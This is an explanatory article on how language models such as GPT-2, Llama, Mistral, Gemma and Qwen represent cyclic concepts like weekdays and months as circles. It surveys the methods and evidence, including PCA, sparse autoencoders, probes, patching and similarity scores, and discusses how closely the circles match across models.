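# Circular representations of weekdays, months and other cyclic concepts in different language models

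## What does it mean for a language model to place weekdays on a circle?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents every word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. When researchers plot the vectors for the seven weekday names, the points often fall around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a circle too. Weekdays, months and clock hours are cyclic concepts, meaning sets of items in which the first follows the last. The circles appear in several model families (models from one developer that share a design and a training line), including OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. Nobody programmed the circles in, and researchers disagree about why separately built models arrive at the same shape. Some point to the text that the models learn from,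 and others to the calculations that the models have to perform.

### From the word "Monday" to a vector

A language model given the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. In the three models that Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied in *Spokes, not a Ring*, each weekday name is a single token, so each day corresponds to one vector.

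The model looks up a starting vector for the token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. All these models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

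"Monday" therefore has a different vector at every layer, and the vector also depends on the words before it. Researchers pick a layer, run many prompts and average the resulting vectors for each day to get its centroid. Gupta and colleagues got seven centroids from 140 prompts, putting each day into 20 sentence templates. Averaging matters because vectors for the same day vary widely. In short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the same team found that these vectors scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days alike. Removing that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius.

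A residual stream vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest, and no single number has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the model's weights along with it, without changing any output. A circle can therefore lie in a plane at any angle to the coordinate axes, so researchers have to find the plane.

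The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the overall mean, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then finds the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping two of these directions gives a two-dimensional picture. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes the method as encoding the most important directions and setting the others to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence.

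In this literature, a "circle" is a closed loop in calendar order that looks roughly round in a two-dimensional view. That view leaves out some of the structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) usually finds its circles in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the concept is active. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replots weekday and month vectors from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and shows that the loops weave up and down through the third.

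### Seven points and their harmonics

On an ideal circle the seven days divide 360 degrees into steps of 360/7, or 51.4 degrees. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and day *d* has the coordinates

(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)).

If the seven weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both are a straight-line distance of 0.87 from Monday, while Thursday and Friday are the farthest from it, at 1.95. If the days are instead placed one unit apart on a line from Monday to Sunday, Tuesday is 1 away from Monday and Sunday is 6 away, even though Sunday and Monday are consecutive days. On the circle, the distance between two days depends on how many days apart they are in the shorter direction.

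Models only approximate this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring days of 44 to 60 degrees.

The plain circle is also called the first harmonic, a sine and cosine pair that completes one turn per week. Other harmonics complete two or three turns in the same time, and they put the same seven days in a different order. The angles, in degrees, are these:

| Day | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
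|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51 | 103 | 154 |
| Wednesday | 103 | 206 | 309 |
| Thursday | 154 | 309 | 103 |
| Friday | 206 | 51 | 257 |
| Saturday | 257 | 154 | 51 |
| Sunday | 309 | 257 | 206 |

In the second harmonic, Monday's neighbours are Thursday and Friday, and in the third they are Wednesday and Saturday. A fourth harmonic would add nothing, because going forwards around the circle four times in a week puts each day at the same point as going backwards three times.

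Seven centroids with their mean removed span at most six dimensions, and three harmonics supply two coordinates each, so any arrangement of the seven is a mixture of the three harmonics. A model's weekdays are circular when the first harmonic outweighs the other two. A modest amount of the second or third bends the loop out of its plane, which would produce the kind of weaving that Modell and colleagues plotted. The twelve months allow five pairs of coordinates, plus a single coordinate that alternates between odd and even months.

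### Why one direction is too few

The circles attracted attention partly because they conflicted with the linear representation hypothesis, a popular idea that neural networks store each concept as a direction in the space of vectors. Its best-known illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

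Engels and colleagues separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that a model's state is a sum of a small number of representations. The weekday circle contradicts the first claim but not the second.

A circle of weekdays needs two dimensions because a single direction gives each day only one number. Seven different numbers have a lowest and a highest, so the loop has to break between them. If the model kept only the cosine of each day's angle, with Monday at 1, Monday's two neighbours would be equally close to it. But Tuesday and Sunday would both be at 0.62, and the model would need the sine to tell them apart. The two coordinates also depend on each other, since a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the sine. Engels and colleagues made this kind of dependence part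 of their definition of a genuinely multidimensional feature.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The circles are evidence against the strong version. Hardly any finding could count against the weak version, so they doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), concedes that the usual wording had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. Only the second matters much to Olah, and a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle still marks a direction from the centre, so a search for "Tuesday" alone will find one. That seems right, but a researcher who catalogued the seven weekday directions without comparing them would miss that the days form a circle.

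### What probes, patching and steering can show

A plot shows a shape and says nothing about whether the model uses it. Researchers have three main tools for going further.

A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that researchers fit to extract a fact from a model's vectors. For their circular probe, Engels and colleagues take the top five principal components of the vectors at the weekday token and fit the linear map that brings the vectors closest to their days' ideal places on a unit circle. Using only five components guards against a spurious fit, because in six or more dimensions a linear map with an offset can generally place seven points exactly on a circle in any order.

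Even a sound probe shows only that information can be read from a model, not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Switching off the features that both the probe and the model's behaviour depended on flipped up to 27% of the outputs, while switching off an equal number that only the probe depended on flipped 6%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite case in image models that count objects, where altering some parts of the network changed the answer even though probes could recover little from them.

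Patching tests whether a model uses a representation by replacing part of the model's activation during a run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried the difference between the prompts. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues overwrote only the position on the circle, in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". If that position is changed to Friday's, a model that relies on the circle should answer "Sunday".

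They also replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, so that no second copy of the day could interfere. A success under those conditions shows that the circle is enough to carry the day to later layers, but does not establish whether the model normally uses it when the rest of the vector is intact. Failures are harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may have redundant circuits for the same job, or that the transplanted value may not suit its new context. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also change with how the experimenter corrupts the input or scores the output.

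Steering gradually moves a vector inside the model and tracks how the output changes. The simplest form adds the difference between two centroids, such as Thursday's minus Monday's, which moves the vector in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this straight route with a smooth curve through all the weekday centroids. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is about 0.22 of a radius from the centre, where no weekday lies. Straight routes made the model's probabilities jump between days that are not neighbours, while the curved route moved them through Tuesday and Wednesday in turn. Steering can therefore show that the output depends on the vector's position, but not that the model ever visits the in-between positions on its own, because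 the experimenter put the vector there.

### Two explanations

According to the text-statistics explanation, models share the circle because their training texts share the same co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often two words appear near each other relative to what their separate frequencies would predict. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, a property called translation symmetry, and proved that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle. They also found the month circle in plain word embeddings, which are learned only from these statistics.

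The task-use explanation says that models share the circle because they all need it for the same computations, especially calendar arithmetic. The idea is attractive because adding days on a circle is a rotation. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7, and adding three days rotates it another 154.3 degrees to 360, which is Monday again, with no separate step for the end of the week. Small transformers trained only on wrap-around addition develop circular representations, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), who test the idea in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, call it a natural hypothesis that large models work the same way.

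Text statistics may produce the weekday circle in some models, and the need to calculate may produce it in others. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) showed that a network can learn similar periodic features for ordinary numbers from either general text or practice at addition. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about a model that was trained on plenty of text and cannot do calendar arithmetic. That model should still have the circle if text statistics produce it, but the circle should be missing or much weaker if it comes from the need to calculate.

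GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it does about as well as guessing at arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues found that it got 8 of 49 weekday sums and 10 of 144 month sums right, where guessing would average 7 and 12. This is a problem for the strict form of the task-use explanation, though a defender could answer that GPT-2 needs the circle for something easier than arithmetic, such as predicting the next day in a timetable. Models that calculate well are less help in deciding between the explanations, because both predict that such models will have the circle. Llama 3 8B has it and solved 143 of the 144 month sums, but that alone doesn't show whether it used the circle to solve them.

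## Which models and which concepts show the circle?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B with a search that used no information about the calendar. Researchers have since found days, months or dates arranged in order in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and in simple word vectors made without a transformer. The list of concepts has grown more slowly than the list of models. The signs of the zodiac fit a circle poorly, and musical notes in scale order don't fit one at all. The years of the twentieth century looked circular in the first plots but turned out to lie on an open curve.

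### How a search for clusters turned up the calendar

The search relied on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's vectors into simpler parts. An autoencoder holds a long list of directions, called dictionary elements, and rebuilds each vector *x* as a weighted sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here the *d*'s are the dictionary elements and the *f*'s are non-negative weights. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt vector and penalises nonzero weights, so most weights end up at zero. Engels and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with about 25,000 elements for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 elements for each of three layers.

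Grouping an autoencoder's elements by similarity should recover a circle, even though each element is a single direction. If only two elements covered the circle's plane, the autoencoder would need both for almost every day, which the penalty discourages. Placing many elements around the circle and using a few at a time incurs a smaller penalty. When Engels and colleagues gave an autoencoder ten elements for a single artificial circle, the elements spread out around it. Neighbouring elements then point in similar directions, so they should end up in the same group.

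The search had four steps:

1. Group the dictionary elements by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2 this gave 1,000 clusters. In Mistral, the team linked each element to its two most similar ones, cut every link below 0.5 and treated whatever was still connected as a cluster, which gave about 2,700.
2. Run the model's vectors through the autoencoder and rebuild them from one cluster's elements alone, skipping any vector that uses none of them.
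3. Project the rebuilt vectors onto planes with PCA.
4. Look at the planes for recognisable shapes, or score them automatically.

The cut-off of 0.5 suits the days of the week because neighbouring days on an ideal circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while days two steps apart have −0.22. Monday's element would therefore link to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and so on, connecting all seven.

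The automatic scores test whether a two-dimensional cloud of points combines two simpler features. The separability index tests for independent coordinates, such as latitude and longitude. A program rotates the plane through 1,000 angles, estimates at each one how strongly the two coordinates depend on each other, and keeps the lowest value, so a high index means that the coordinates are hard to separate. The mixture index tests for features that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. It measures the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band across the plane, and a large share suggests a mixture. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, because its coordinates depend on each other and its points don't crowd into one band.

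Engels and colleagues averaged each score over several planes, then ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th. These ranks are high, but the team had already picked out the three clusters by eye after looking through about 500. Combining the scores differently put the weekdays 8th and the years 12th but dropped the months to 105th. Neither score takes calendar order into account, so a cluster can rank high without representing anything as a circle.

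The team inspected about 2,000 of Mistral's clusters and found the weekdays and months again, but no other clear example of a feature that needs two dimensions. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, the clustering misses them, or people fail to recognise them in a plot.

The shape they found is closer to a cone than to a flat circle, because the first principal component tracks the concept's intensity. The circle shrinks towards a point as the intensity falls, so weaker examples lie closer to its centre. Modell and colleagues scaled every Mistral vector to length one before replotting them. This removes the differences in intensity and leaves a single loop, which makes its bends in the third dimension easier to see.

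### From two models to several families

A circle is much easier to find when one knows which words to look for. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B short calendar arithmetic problems and applied PCA to the vectors at the weekday or month token, without using an autoencoder. In many but not all layers, the first two components showed the circle. Llama's months were in order around the circle by layer 5.

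Karkada and colleagues found the month circle in word embeddings that have no layers, only one fixed vector per word, learned from Wikipedia. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, got the same result with vectors calculated from word counts in text8, a Wikipedia extract of 17 million tokens. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with 30 in an ideal circle.

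May causes problems because the word "may" is usually a verb. Storan and colleagues had to separate the two meanings before counting, and Karkada and colleagues left May out of one of their plots. A transformer can use the rest of the sentence to tell the meanings apart. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

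*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic comparison of shapes. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling tests seven candidate shapes, including a line, a semicircle, a circle and a set of separate clusters, and measures how well each one fits. With PCA, researchers have to identify the shape themselves.

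To test the circle, the method gives each date a position from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. If two dates are a fraction δ of the year apart, their ideal distance is the straight line between them across a circle of radius 1:

2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

The distance between dates three months apart should be about 1.41, and between dates six months apart it should be 2. The program then fits a linear map that projects the model's vectors into three dimensions, with distances as close as possible to the ideal ones. The score, called stress, measures the remaining mismatch on examples that the program didn't use for fitting.

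Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts in which three people each did something on a different date, such as taking a bus on 16 January, and asked who did it first. In Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, a circle was the shape that best fitted the dates. Finding the earliest date in a year only requires a line from January to December, and a circle could even get in the way by putting 31 December beside 1 January. The models therefore seem more likely to have learned the circle from text than to have formed it because the task required it.

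The question did affect the vectors at the end of the prompt. When the team asked who was born in a particular season, these vectors formed separate clusters, although the sentences with the dates were the same. The team also added noise to the part of Llama 3.2 3B's vectors that held the date. Noise in as few as two of those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy clearly depends on that part of the vector, but the experiment can't show that it depends on a circle, because noise would damage the date in any arrangement.

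The best figures for weekdays in newer models come from *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026), which mainly studies what happens when a prompt redefines the order of the days. As a baseline, David and Fomin also measured the weekdays in Gemma-4 31B and Qwen-3.5 27B with no order stated. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the 21 pairs of days by their distance in the model and by their distance on an ideal circle, then correlates the two rankings. Gemma scored 0.59 and Qwen 0.77, where 1 means that the rankings agree completely.

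The table lists where researchers have found these arrangements.

| Model | Concept | Layer and token | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Weekdays, months | Layer 7 | Sparse autoencoder, PCA plot | Engels and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | Years 1900–1999 (open curve) | Layer 7, year token | Sparse autoencoder, 3D plot, rank correlation | Modell and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Weekdays, months | Layer 8 | Sparse autoencoder, PCA plot | Engels and colleagues |
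| Llama 3 8B | Months | Layer 5, month token | PCA plot | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weekdays | Layer 28 | PCA plot, fitted curve | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 2 2B | Dates of the year | Best-fitting layer, end of prompt | Supervised scaling, shuffled-label control | Tiblias and colleagues |
| Gemma-4 31B | Weekdays | Layer 45 of 60, weekday token | RSA | David and Fomin |
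| Qwen-3.5 27B | Weekdays | Layer 48 of 64, weekday token | RSA | David and Fomin |
| Wikipedia word embeddings | Months | One vector per word | PCA plot beside a predicted curve | Karkada and colleagues |
| Vectors from text8 word counts | Months | One vector per word | Match to predicted circles, shuffled-label test | Storan and colleagues |
| OpenAI text embeddings | Dates, colours | One vector per phrase | 3D plot, distance correlations | Modell and colleagues |

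Llama 3.1 70B is the largest of these models with a published size. The leading commercial chatbots are missing because researchers need a model's weights to read its layers. Researchers can study OpenAI's embedding model without its weights because it returns a vector of 3,072 numbers for each phrase a customer submits.

### Plots, scores and null tests

The evidence in the table varies a good deal in strength. For GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the claim that the days and months are in calendar order rests on PCA plots. A plot can be good evidence for the months, because there are nearly 20 million ways to arrange twelve months around a loop, ignoring starting point and direction, and the right order is very unlikely to appear by chance. Seven weekdays allow only 360 arrangements. Engels and colleagues looked at the first four components of each cluster, which form six different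 planes, and the odds of a chance match in at least one of them are roughly 1 in 60. The weekday evidence is still fairly convincing, but much weaker than the evidence for the months.

A null test replaces this kind of estimate with a direct comparison. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that "March" may now name October's vector, and measures the fit again. When Storan and colleagues did this for the months, the average cosine similarity between the vectors and their predicted positions fell from 0.96 to 0.35. Tiblias and colleagues found consistently high stress (a poor fit) with randomised labels, so their method doesn't fit the expected shape to any data it is given. Choosing between the shapes was harder because several often fitted almost equally well, and the team had to resample the data 500 times to identify the best one.

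David and Fomin ran a shuffled-label test for the orders they imposed by prompt, but not for the natural weekday order. Straight lines can also score fairly high in RSA against a circle. Seven evenly spaced points on a line, compared by ordinary distance, would score about 0.62 against the ideal circle, and twelve would score about 0.68. This is because most pairs that are close on the line are also close on the circle, and only the few pairs with one point near each end disagree. When David and Fomin told Qwen in a prompt that the days formed an open line, the days' arrangement still scored 0.65 against the circle, compared with 0.77 when the prompt stated no order. A score of 0.6 is therefore good evidence that the days are in order, but weak evidence that Sunday is next to Monday.

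The weekdays in these two models are also far from flat. David and Fomin measured their effective dimension, which describes how many directions the points spread over. It is 2 for a flat, evenly spaced circle and can't exceed 6 for seven points. Gemma's weekdays came to 4.8 and Qwen's to 5.0. If the plane of the circle is the only one that stands out and the rest of the variation is spread evenly, the circle would be the largest single pattern among the seven days, and its plane would hold a little over half of the total variation.

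### Why the twentieth century does not close

Engels and colleagues described GPT-2's representations of years as circular, like those of days and months. The years do curve around most of a loop in two dimensions, but Modell and colleagues plotted the same layer-7 vectors in three dimensions and found a curve with two ends. They linked each year to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path from 1900 to every other year. The order of the years by path length had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their calendar order.

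Karkada and colleagues use the same theory for the months and the years, and it predicts a closed loop for the months and an open curve for the years. In both cases, words that are close in time occur together more often. The months have no first or last member, because December leads into January every year, and texts often mention the two together. The range of years runs from 1900 to 1999, and a writer discussing one of those endpoints has little reason to mention the other.

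It also explains why the open curve can look like a circle. The first components of PCA capture the slowest changes along a sequence. In a sequence with two ends, the slowest change runs from low at one end to high at the other, and the next slowest is high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives a U, which can look like a circle with a small gap if its ends bend inwards. Faster changes produce the ripples that appear in three dimensions. A round-looking plot is therefore not enough to show that an ordered sequence is a cycle, and one also has to check whether the last item is beside the first.

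GPT-2's representations of years are also unevenly spaced, with recent years farther apart. Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve fit the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They tried the logarithm only after evenly spaced years failed to fit, so the result is a good description of the data rather than a successful prediction. A likely reason for the wider spacing is that GPT-2's training text covered recent years in more detail.

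### Colours

Hue is also a cycle, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Modell and colleagues took colour names from a large online survey, put each into a short sentence and sent the sentences to OpenAI's embedding model. The resulting vectors formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. The team thought it only weakly plausible that distances along the loop match distances in hue. For dates of the year in the same model, the correlation between distances along the loop and distances in time was 0.97.

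The choice of colours probably helped to produce the loop. Modell and colleagues removed the names of low-saturation colours, such as greys, along with very bright colours and some outliers. On a colour wheel, grey is in the middle and saturated colours are around the edge. Even if a model's colour representations filled the whole disc, this selection would leave a loop. The plot is good evidence that the hues are in order, but it doesn't show that the middle is empty.

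In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested a much wider range of colours. They used thousands of human-written descriptions in several languages, from "dark green" to "shark skin", and six models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, one of which can also process images. They compared distances in each model with distances in CIE-LAB, a standard colour map where distance approximates how different two colours look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0 and 0.2. The match was usually best in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores three to four times as high as those without one.

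The models' arrangements of colours matched more closely between languages than they matched human vision. Scores for two languages within the same model ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and were highest in the early layers. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour, which only partly follows how colours look.

Neither result shows whether models represent hues in a circle. CIE-LAB includes lightness and saturation as well as hue, so a model could arrange hues perfectly and still match the full CIE-LAB space poorly. Loyola and colleagues' closest test of hue alone is a probe that separates warm colours from cool ones, which was 96.7% accurate at layer 6 of Mistral 7B. But the probe only needs a straight line between the warm and cool hues, so it could be just as accurate if the hues on each side were in the wrong order.

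### The zodiac and musical notes

The signs of the zodiac follow one another through the year as the months do, but they form a poor circle. David and Fomin report that weekdays, months and clock hours get RSA scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 when the prompt doesn't state their order, while the twelve signs get only about 0.3. A straight line of twelve points would score 0.68. A cyclic order in the world is evidently not enough to produce a circle in the model. The signs may score lower because they are rarer in text. Astrology also sorts them into fire, earth, air and water signs, and each group contains three signs spaced four places apart. If the model represents the signs in each group as similar, signs from distant parts of the circle end up closer together.

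Musical notes score below zero, which means that adjacent notes in the scale tend to be farther apart in the model than non-adjacent ones. The notes could form a circle, because a scale starts again after seven notes, but David and Fomin describe them as a line ordered by pitch. A line can't fully explain the negative score, because seven notes in a neat line would have a clearly positive one.

A model could also get a low score by arranging the notes in a circle in a different order. Musicians often order notes by fifths, in steps such as C to G and G to D. If a model placed the seven notes from C to B evenly around a circle in that order, its score against the ordinary scale would be −0.5. This is only a possibility, but it means that a low score is evidence against one particular order, not against circles in general.

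Chords form a circle of fifths when the training data is music. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach, and used the counts to calculate a vector for each chord. The major chords formed one circle and the minor chords another, interleaved with the first. They found the same structure in layer 3 of ChordBERT, a network that learns to fill in missing chords. Bach's chords often move by fifths, so chords a fifth apart become neighbours on the circle even though their root notes are not next to each other in the scale.

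## How closely do the circles match from model to model?

Models from several families place the weekdays in calendar order around a circle. The spacing could still differ, with one model putting Saturday very close to Sunday and another spacing all seven days evenly. It is still unknown whether the circles match in anything finer than order, because researchers have compared each model's circle with an ideal circle and not with another model's.

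The text-statistics and task-use explanations both predict calendar order, but they may predict different spacing between the days. Adding three days is the same rotation whatever the starting day, so calendar arithmetic doesn't favour uneven spacing. Text statistics might, because writers often mention Saturday and Sunday together. If separately trained models shared the same uneven gaps, that would favour the text-statistics explanation.

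### Four grades of agreement

| What the two models share | How to check it | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic order | Find the shortest closed route through the centroids | Wednesday is next to Friday in one model only |
| Angular gaps | Measure the angle between neighbouring days in the plane of the circle | Saturday and Sunday are 44 degrees apart in one model and 60 in the other |
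| Strengths of the harmonics | Measure how much of the variation each harmonic accounts for | The loop is flat in one model and strongly bent in the other |
| The whole arrangement, up to a rotation | Find the rotation that best maps one set of centroids onto the other | The loop bends upwards at Tuesday in one model and at Friday in the other |

If a rotation maps one model's centroids exactly onto another's, the two models agree on everything in the table, because a rotation changes no distances or angles. This is the strictest match one could reasonably require, since each model's coordinate axes are arbitrary. But two models can agree on everything in the table even if no rotation maps one onto the other. For example, they can have identical gaps in the plane of the circle but differ outside it, or have equally strong harmonics that bend the loop at different days.

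To find the strength of harmonic *k*, number the days from *d* = 0 to 6, subtract the overall mean from each centroid **c**, and add up the results with two sets of weights:

**a**ₖ = Σ **c**_d cos(2π*kd*/7)

**b**ₖ = Σ **c**_d sin(2π*kd*/7)

The strength of harmonic k is |**a**ₖ|² + |**b**ₖ|², and its share of the variation is that strength divided by the total for all three harmonics. Karkada and colleagues derive the shape of the month loop from co-occurrence statistics. If they are right, models trained on similar text should have harmonics of similar strength as well as the same order.

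### RSA, Procrustes alignment and effective dimension

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two rankings of the 21 pairs of days by distance. David and Fomin subtract the mean of the seven centroids and define the distance between days *i* and *j* as

D(*i*, *j*) = 1 − cos(**c**ᵢ, **c**ⱼ),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The score is then:

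RSA(A, B) = corr(rank D_A, rank D_B)

B can be a second model or an ideal circle. Because RSA uses ranks, it mostly measures whether two models agree on the order of the days. It responds only weakly to the sizes of the gaps between them.

Procrustes alignment tests for a rotation directly. Put each model's centred centroids in a table with one row per day, and scale both tables so that the squares of their entries add up to 1. Then look for the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimises

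‖A − B*Q*‖².

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a critique of similarity measures, gives the standard solution. This solution factorises the product of the two tables, BᵀA, into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe rotations and Σ holds non-negative numbers called singular values. The best *Q* is *UV*ᵀ. With the scaling used here, the singular values sum to 1 when the two arrangements match perfectly, so their sum can serve as a score.

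Effective dimension describes one model at a time. If λ₁ to λ₆ are the variances along the six principal components of the seven centroids, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ₆)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₆²).

Two models with similar harmonics will have similar effective dimensions, but models with similar effective dimensions can have different harmonics. For example, an evenly spaced circle of weekdays has an effective dimension of exactly 2 whether the days are in calendar order or in the order of the second harmonic, which puts Monday between Thursday and Friday.

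### Why seven days make agreement look strong

The weekdays can be arranged around a circle in only 360 different orders if direction is ignored. With Monday fixed, the other six days can follow in 6! = 720 ways, and ignoring direction halves that number. By the same calculation, the twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders.

David and Fomin found that seven days can be too few to identify a single order. They gave a model a scrambled order of the days in a prompt and scored the resulting arrangement against all 5,040 ways of labelling seven points. Fifteen labellings, including the scrambled order, tied for the best score. Fourteen of these described the same circle with a different starting point or direction, and the other was a different order that fit equally well. Such ties are easy to get because seven evenly spaced points on a circle have only three distinct distances between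 them (one, two or three steps), each shared by seven pairs of days.

The three distances also explain why two models can have a high RSA score without agreeing on any details. Suppose that in both models every one-step pair is closer than every two-step pair, and every two-step pair is closer than every three-step pair. The one-step pairs then take ranks 1 to 7 in both models, the two-step pairs 8 to 14 and the three-step pairs 15 to 21. If the ranks within each group are unrelated between the models, the RSA score averages 0.89. The lowest possible score is 0.78, which occurs when one model reverses the other's ranking within every group. For the months, the average is 0.97.

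Real gaps can easily meet this condition. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B. On a flat, round circle with gaps in that range, two neighbouring gaps add up to 88 to 120 degrees and three add up to at least 132, so the groups never overlap. Any two models with such gaps would score at least 0.78, whichever days were close together in each.

Procrustes scores are also high for flat circles with the days in the same order. If each day's angle differs by up to 10 degrees between two models after the best rotation, the score is still about 0.98 or higher. In an arrangement that is far from flat, with all seven points equally far from one another, a rotation or reflection can swap any two points without changing the shape, so the score is perfect even if the labels are wrong.

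That extreme case has an effective dimension of 6. David and Fomin measured 4.8 in Gemma-4 31B and 5.0 in Qwen-3.5 27B, which are both closer to that case than to a flat circle. A model with 57% of its variation in one harmonic and the rest spread evenly would have an effective dimension of 4.8. If two such models differed in their dominant harmonic, so that one put the days in calendar order and the other put Monday between Thursday and Friday, the best rotation would still score 0.92.

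A more informative test removes the similarity that comes from both models having the days in the right order. One way is to subtract 51.4 degrees from each gap and correlate the seven remainders between the models. If both models place Saturday and Sunday unusually close together and Wednesday and Thursday unusually far apart, the correlation will be positive. But with only seven gaps, it needs to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test. For the twelve gaps between months, the threshold is about 0.58.

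### What the published weekday figures show

Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the centroids of the seven days follows calendar order in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. If the order in each model were random, the chance of all three matching the calendar would be 1 in 360³, or about 1 in 47 million. This is good evidence that the three model families share the cyclic order. In Llama, the order also held at every layer from 2 to 28.

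The same team reports a range of angular gaps between the days for Llama but no angles for Mistral or GPT-2 XL. For those two models, the appendices give only ratios comparing how sensitive later layers are to changes between the days and at the days, and the spacing can't be worked out from these. The Llama figures aren't broken down by day, so they don't show whether the narrowest gap falls at the weekend.

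Measuring the gaps precisely enough to compare them would take more prompts. Even without the shift that context causes, vectors for the same day in web text scatter by 0.23 of the circle's radius. If the scatter is similar in the 20 sentence templates that Gupta and colleagues used, the error in each gap would be about 3 degrees, while the largest departure from even spacing in Llama is only about 8 degrees. A few hundred templates would reduce the error to below 1 degree.

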